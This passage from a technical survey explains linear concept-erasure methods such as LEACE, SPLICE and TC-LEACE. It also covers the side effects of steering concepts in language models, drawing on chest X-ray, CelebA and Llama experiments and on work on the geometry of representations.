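Erasure harms the images that follow the usual correlation and helps the exceptions. Since most images follow the correlation, accuracy falls overall.

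He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. By their counts, the two labels correlate at about 0.54. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before erasure, and harder afterwards. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The AUROC of a small non-linear network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because LEACE had made the information inaccessible to linear readouts without removing it.

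### Keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser called SPLICE, which later work calls SPLINCE. It uses labels for the task as well as the concept, and applies a projection matrix P that meets two conditions:

P cov(z, a) = 0 and P cov(z, b) = cov(z, b)

The first condition removes the linear information about A, and the second leaves the covariance with B unchanged. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representations least. A solution exists unless the two covariance vectors point along the same line. The table shows the results of applying three erasers to the 100 images. Before erasure, the covariance between z·v and b is 1.

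| Method | What remains | Covariance of z·v with b | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.74(b − 0.6a)(v − 0.6u) | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (b − 0.6a)v | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| SPLICE | 1.56(b − 0.6a)(v + 0.6u) | 1.00 | 2.13 |

All three methods leave the same quantity, b − 0.6a, which has a correlation of 0.8 with B. SPLICE multiplies it by a larger number than the other two do, which restores its covariance with B to 1 but leaves the correlation at 0.8. SPLICE also changes the representations more than LEACE does. After SPLICE, a fixed classifier that used only b uses 1.56b − 0.94a, so it depends on A more strongly than after LEACE, though in the opposite direction from the original correlation.

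The common factor also explains a theorem about retraining. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, refitting a linear last layer after either one gives identical predictions, provided its weights are not penalized and the best fit is unique. Each erased representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so refitting can undo the difference. In the example, the new layer only has to multiply b − 0.6a by a different number.

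The choice matters if nobody refits the layer, as is usual with large language models, or if the refit penalises large weights. SAL shrinks the useful score, and the penalty discourages scaling it back up. Holstege and colleagues tested penalised refits on two datasets. In biographies, they removed gender while keeping the information about who is a professor. In comments written in three languages, they removed the language while keeping toxicity. They strengthened the correlation between task and concept in the training data and tested on data without it. As the correlation grew, so did SPLICE's advantage over SAL and LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the worst-performing group.

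For the first situation, they edited the last layer of three Llama models, which completed sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the effect of stereotypes and keep the effect of factual gender. All three methods largely removed the effect of stereotypes. Before erasure, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. Afterward, it multiplied them by 0.79 to 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The table gives the same multiplier for the factual score.

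| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE keeps the most factual information in every model, but it also changes the size of the factual effect. It raises the effect by more than half in the two Llama 2 models, as expected from a method that amplifies what remains, but lowers it by almost a third in Llama 3. An experiment on the raw pixels of CelebA also shows amplification. When SPLICE removed smiling and preserved glasses, it tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without.

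In another language task, the models had to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the alternatives in two of the three models. It sometimes fails in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when it will do better than LEACE.

### Erasing a concept within each task group

LEACE hides A only from someone who doesn't know B. Among the images with B, those with A score 0.4 and those without A score 1.6, so they are easy to separate. He and colleagues prove that there is a general conflict between hiding a concept across the whole dataset and hiding it among images with the same task label. If the average representation among images with the same task label doesn't depend on the concept, images with the concept still have a different average over the whole dataset, because more of them have the task label. The averages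 can match only if the two labels are uncorrelated or the representation contains no linear information about the task. SPLICE can't avoid this conflict either.

Their method, TC-LEACE, therefore removes only the differences associated with the concept within each task group. In the 100-image example, it returns b(v + 0.6u). This preserves B completely, and A can be predicted from the result only as well as from B alone.

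| Chest X-rays | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the second row uses the better of a linear and a non-linear classifier. TC-LEACE recovers most of the accuracy that LEACE loses, without revealing more about the tube to someone who already knows the diagnosis. But 0.767 is still well above chance, so a hospital could not rely on either method to keep the treatment private. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of labels, and each test set contained only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the CelebA pairs, the benefit was clear only for strongly correlated attributes and was not statistically significant over all pairs.

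Whether this target is appropriate depends on why the concept is being removed. If a hospital shares representations for diagnosing collapsed lungs, recipients will learn the diagnosis anyway, so there is little point in hiding what it implies about tubes. But an employer who wants gender to be unpredictable from a set of representations must erase it over the whole dataset, even though this also removes information about professions.

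### Correcting only the affected images

All of these methods change every input, including those that never contained the artefact. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a condition to determine which artefacts, if any, to correct for each input. For example, an artefact might be corrected only if an attribution method finds it relevant to the prediction. The network then repeats the later part of its computation with only the selected artefacts suppressed. The paper demonstrates this with P-ClArC.

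In the first table of this section, a condition that detects A perfectly would leave the clean images in the last two rows with their scores of 1 and −1, but it would not help the images that contain A. With the mixed vector, an image with both concepts would still score −0.31, so a blond person with a timestamp would still not be classified as blond. On a test set where every photograph has a timestamp, conditional correction would therefore do as much damage as ordinary correction, unless the vector is accurate.

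The condition that triggers the correction can have the same fault. If it uses the score along u + 0.6v, blond hair raises that score even without a timestamp. With noise in the representation, photographs of blond people would then meet the condition more often than photographs of others, and the network would lose part of the evidence for their hair colour in clean photographs as well. An auditor can check for this by counting how often the correction runs on clean photographs of each group.

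## Sentiment and subject matter in language models: distinct features with overlapping effects

Steering usually adds a concept to a representation rather than removing one, as erasure does. Someone who steers a language model towards positive sentiment expects a more cheerful sentence on the same subject and in the same tense. Steering with a feature that responds only to positive sentiment doesn't guarantee this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether different concepts have separate features and whether changing one feature leaves the other concepts unchanged.

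### Sentences with four known labels

A grammar generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set has 1,007. Two values, such as "positive" and "science", were made to correlate by sampling sentences with both values more often. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test set.

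The language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Both were pretrained, and their weights stayed fixed. Only the probes and sparse autoencoders learned from the correlated sentences, so the experiment varies the data used to fit an explanation method and leaves the model's own training data unchanged.

Mueller and colleagues compared probes with several kinds of autoencoder, including the ReLU and TopK versions described earlier. The most unusual is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the difference between the representations of two sentences. If two sentences differ only in tense, everything they share cancels out, leaving only the tense direction. However, the experiment used random pairs, so many differed in several concepts at once.

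### Features that respond to one concept

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single features match the concepts. For each value, such as "past", the researchers find the feature whose activation correlates most with the label. They then measure that correlation on the test sentences and average the results. Probes began to get worse above a training correlation of 0.5 but had the highest MCC until that correlation reached 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoder was the only variant that stayed stable even at 1, although it scored lower.

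That stability doesn't rule out a single feature that merges the two concepts. If two labels correlate completely, no training pair can differ in just one of them, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can then separate the concepts without further assumptions. They also describe the MCCs as far from ideal, and a feature that represented both concepts equally would still correlate at about 0.7 with each label on the test sentences.

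Two further measures start from a table of how important each feature is for predicting each concept. Here is a small invented example:

| Feature | Importance for sentiment | Importance for domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of a row, and completeness is 1 minus the entropy of a column. Entropy measures how evenly importance is spread, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Each feature in the table predicts only one concept, so disentanglement is 1. Each concept is spread over two of the four features, so completeness is 0.5. A feature that predicted both concepts equally well would have a disentanglement of 0.

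Most of the autoencoders' features responded to a single concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). For most autoencoders, probes improved little beyond about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might change its own concept too little, but would not affect the others.

### Steering one concept shifts others

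To test this, they took the feature that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so that only the steering changed the representation. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

The next table shows how they score the results, again with invented numbers. Each row gives the size of the changes caused by steering one feature.

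| Steered feature | Positive | Science | Past | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Science | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Past | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Independence** | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | |

Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the other concepts, so the first row gives 2.0/(1.0 + 1.0) = 1.0. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the other features' effects on that concept, which are the rest of the column. Both measures can exceed 1. They leave out effects on other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative.

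The actual mean selectivity was below 1 in every case:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Mean independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Some individual features did much better, with a selectivity of up to 1.29.

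These scores sound worse than they are because the denominator sums many small effects. For a tense feature, it covers the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect, but the average per value is a little under half the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average is about an eighth. Steering usually affected its target more than any other single concept, but it also affected many other concepts.

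Raising the correlation in the autoencoders' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two, so this correlation is not the main cause of the side effects. The language models may still have learned to mix concepts because of correlations in their own training text, which the experiment didn't vary.

Complete correlation may have a more visible effect. Mueller and colleagues had Gemma continue "Once upon a time" while steering it towards science. When they used a science feature learned from sentences where science and sentiment were uncorrelated, the story was about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When they used a feature learned from sentences where science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave". They report that features learned under complete correlation tended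 to change several concepts in the generated text, but they give only a few examples and no counts.

### Why separate features have overlapping effects

One possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. Earlier research had found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. They therefore repeated the experiment with the features that most influenced a probe's output, as measured by its gradient. Steering these features had larger effects on the target concepts but was slightly less selective.

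Two features might also interact, so that one changes what the other does. To check this, the researchers steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder tested. In the invented table, steering the "positive" and "science" features together would raise the log-odds of "positive" by 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, where the 0.5 is a predictable side effect of steering "science".

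For the sparse shift autoencoder, the test guarantees this additivity. Mueller and colleagues trained it on the last layer, where the probe also measures the concepts. Steering a feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction d to the representation. If p is the probe's weight vector for another concept, the log-odds of that concept change by the same multiple of p·d. The changes from steering two features therefore always add up, whatever the features represent. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which they trained on a middle layer, because the layers between it and the probe could have made the effects interact.

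The same calculation rules out two causes of the sparse shift autoencoder's side effects. No later layers can mix the concepts, and stronger steering increases the intended effect and the side effects in the same proportion. The side effects occur because d is not at right angles to the other concepts' probes. High disentanglement doesn't prevent this, because disentanglement depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, while steering uses the decoder direction. The encoder and decoder can differ, as absorption showed.

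Measuring these effects with a probe also has drawbacks. Mueller and colleagues trained the probe on uncorrelated sentences, and on ordinary test sentences it detected each concept accurately without responding to the others. But setting a feature to five times its normal maximum can produce representations unlike any the probe was trained on, and the probe's output can change without a change in what the model writes. The generated sentences are also much simpler than natural text, and the study covers only four concepts in two small models, so it can't show how common such side effects are elsewhere.

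### Which right angle matters

Two steering directions can overlap without causing side effects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions are not orthogonal. Probes can still recover both features perfectly because each feature's probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Steering along the "happy" direction therefore leaves the "cat" score unchanged.

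*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines this distinction precisely for the last step of a language model. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that much earlier research assumes the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders and steering.

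At its last step, a language model turns the text so far into a vector λ. Each word y in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(y), and the probability that it comes next is proportional to

exp(λ·γ(y))

Training depends only on these probabilities. Replacing every word vector γ with Aγ and every text vector λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves all the dot products the same. The model therefore makes the same predictions, but the angles between its word vectors can be very different.

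Suppose the change from "king" to "queen" follows the direction (1, 0), and the change from "king" to the French "roi" follows (0, 1), so the gender and language directions are orthogonal. A transformation that adds half of the second coordinate to the first leaves the gender direction at (1, 0) but changes the language direction to (0.5, 1). The angle between them is now 63 degrees, although the model behaves identically. An ordinary right angle between two word directions therefore can't show by itself that a model treats the concepts separately.

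Park and colleagues propose an inner product, a generalised dot product, that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both at once.

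The inner product they use is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary. It is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

Each concept now has two directions. Its word direction is used to probe λ, and its word direction multiplied by Cov(γ)⁻¹ is used to steer λ. If gender and language were uncorrelated and had equal variance before the transformation, the steering direction for gender is (1, −0.5). This is perpendicular to the language direction, (0.5, 1), so steering along it changes gender without changing language. Steering along gender's word direction, (1, 0), would also change the language score by 0.5.

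Park and colleagues find the word directions by averaging the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen", which are meant to differ in only one concept. If French texts were mostly about men, the difference between "king" and "roi" would not reflect that correlation, although an ordinary probe for French could pick it up.

### What the inner product assumes

The formula requires separable concepts to be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, where each word counts once no matter how common it is. This is a weaker requirement than being uncorrelated in text. For example, French texts can be mostly about men even if French has as many feminine words as masculine ones.

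If the assumption fails, the inner product introduces a new error. Suppose two concepts have orthogonal word directions and equal variance, but correlate at 0.6 across the vocabulary. Under the new inner product, their cosine is −0.6 instead of 0, and steering one up by 1 lowers the other by 0.6. Park and colleagues found that a change from lower to upper case overlapped with most of the language changes they tested, and suggest that this is because languages have different capitalisation rules. German capitalises all its nouns, for example, so language and capitalisation are probably correlated across the vocabulary.

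The derivation also assumes that a suitable inner product exists and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions (4,096 in LLaMA 2 7B, the model Park and colleagues tested). Even with these assumptions, the derivation doesn't determine the relative scales of the concepts. Park and colleagues choose the simplest option and say they have no principle for preferring it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and language. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the word pairs pointed in a consistent direction. Most of the directions were nearly orthogonal under the inner product the paper proposes, apart from groups of related concepts such as verb forms.

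Park and colleagues also steered the model as it continued prompts such as "Long live the". Steering towards "female" made "queen" rather than "king" the most likely next word, without changing the log-odds of "King" against "king". Mueller and colleagues rarely found such selective steering. But Park and colleagues tested only single words and the last layer, whereas most of Mueller and colleagues' autoencoders use a middle layer. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

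The steering results are stronger evidence than the near-right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this paper and a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, shows that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. The same happened with meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with untrained word vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence about a concept unless it is compared with this baseline.

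Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, acknowledge this problem and focus on the pairs that are not orthogonal. They applied the inner product to 28 pairs of European languages in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most directions were nearly orthogonal unless they shared a language, and the exceptions tended to involve similar languages, a pattern that whitening alone would not explain. Steering along these directions changed the log-odds systematically but gave only limited control over the generated text, so a shift in log-odds is weak evidence that a model will write differently.

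### Side effects in larger models

Tests that measure generated answers also find side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards goals such as fewer hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and less social bias, then measured what else changed on 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

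The average covers all datasets except those for the behaviour being steered. Because the formula squares the changes, a rise on one dataset can't cancel a fall on another. If one of two scores rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.3, entanglement is about 0.22.

Steering against hallucination also changed which political statements the models agreed with. The shift ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model. This side effect probably comes from the particular model and steering vector, since a fixed link between accuracy and political opinion would shift every model in the same direction. Siu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Their standard procedure rejects steering settings that change the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, but it doesn't check specific behaviours such as political agreement.

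Side effects can also grow as steering gets stronger. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by refining it over several steps. Steering 20 features gave strong control of sentiment, with classifier scores of 71–84% and modest effects on topic and style. Steering 50 features strengthened the sentiment further, so it would look better to a user who measured only sentiment, but in one model, SEDD, the formality score also rose from 57.7% to 94.5%.

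Steering several concepts at once requires combining their vectors. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding two vectors works reliably when they are nearly orthogonal and less reliably as their cosine similarity rises. For example, vectors for output language and conciseness were harder to combine in later layers, where they were more similar. Additive effects on a probe therefore do not guarantee that the model's text will follow both instructions.

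Personality traits are even harder to separate, because many are related in meaning or in how people write about them. *PERSONA* (2026) finds that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, and suggests that descriptions of anxious people often mention poor attention or clumsiness. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five traits commonly used in psychology work well as probes but steer unreliably. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them.

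*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried to separate such traits by making their steering directions orthogonal. Originally, the direction for agreeableness had a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism and 0.37 with openness. Orthogonalizing the directions reduced these overlaps but substantially weakened the steering, perhaps because the traits share components that the model needs to write coherent text. If Park and colleagues' account also holds in the layers where people steer, each steering direction should instead be orthogonal to the other traits' probes, and the steering directions can still overlap.
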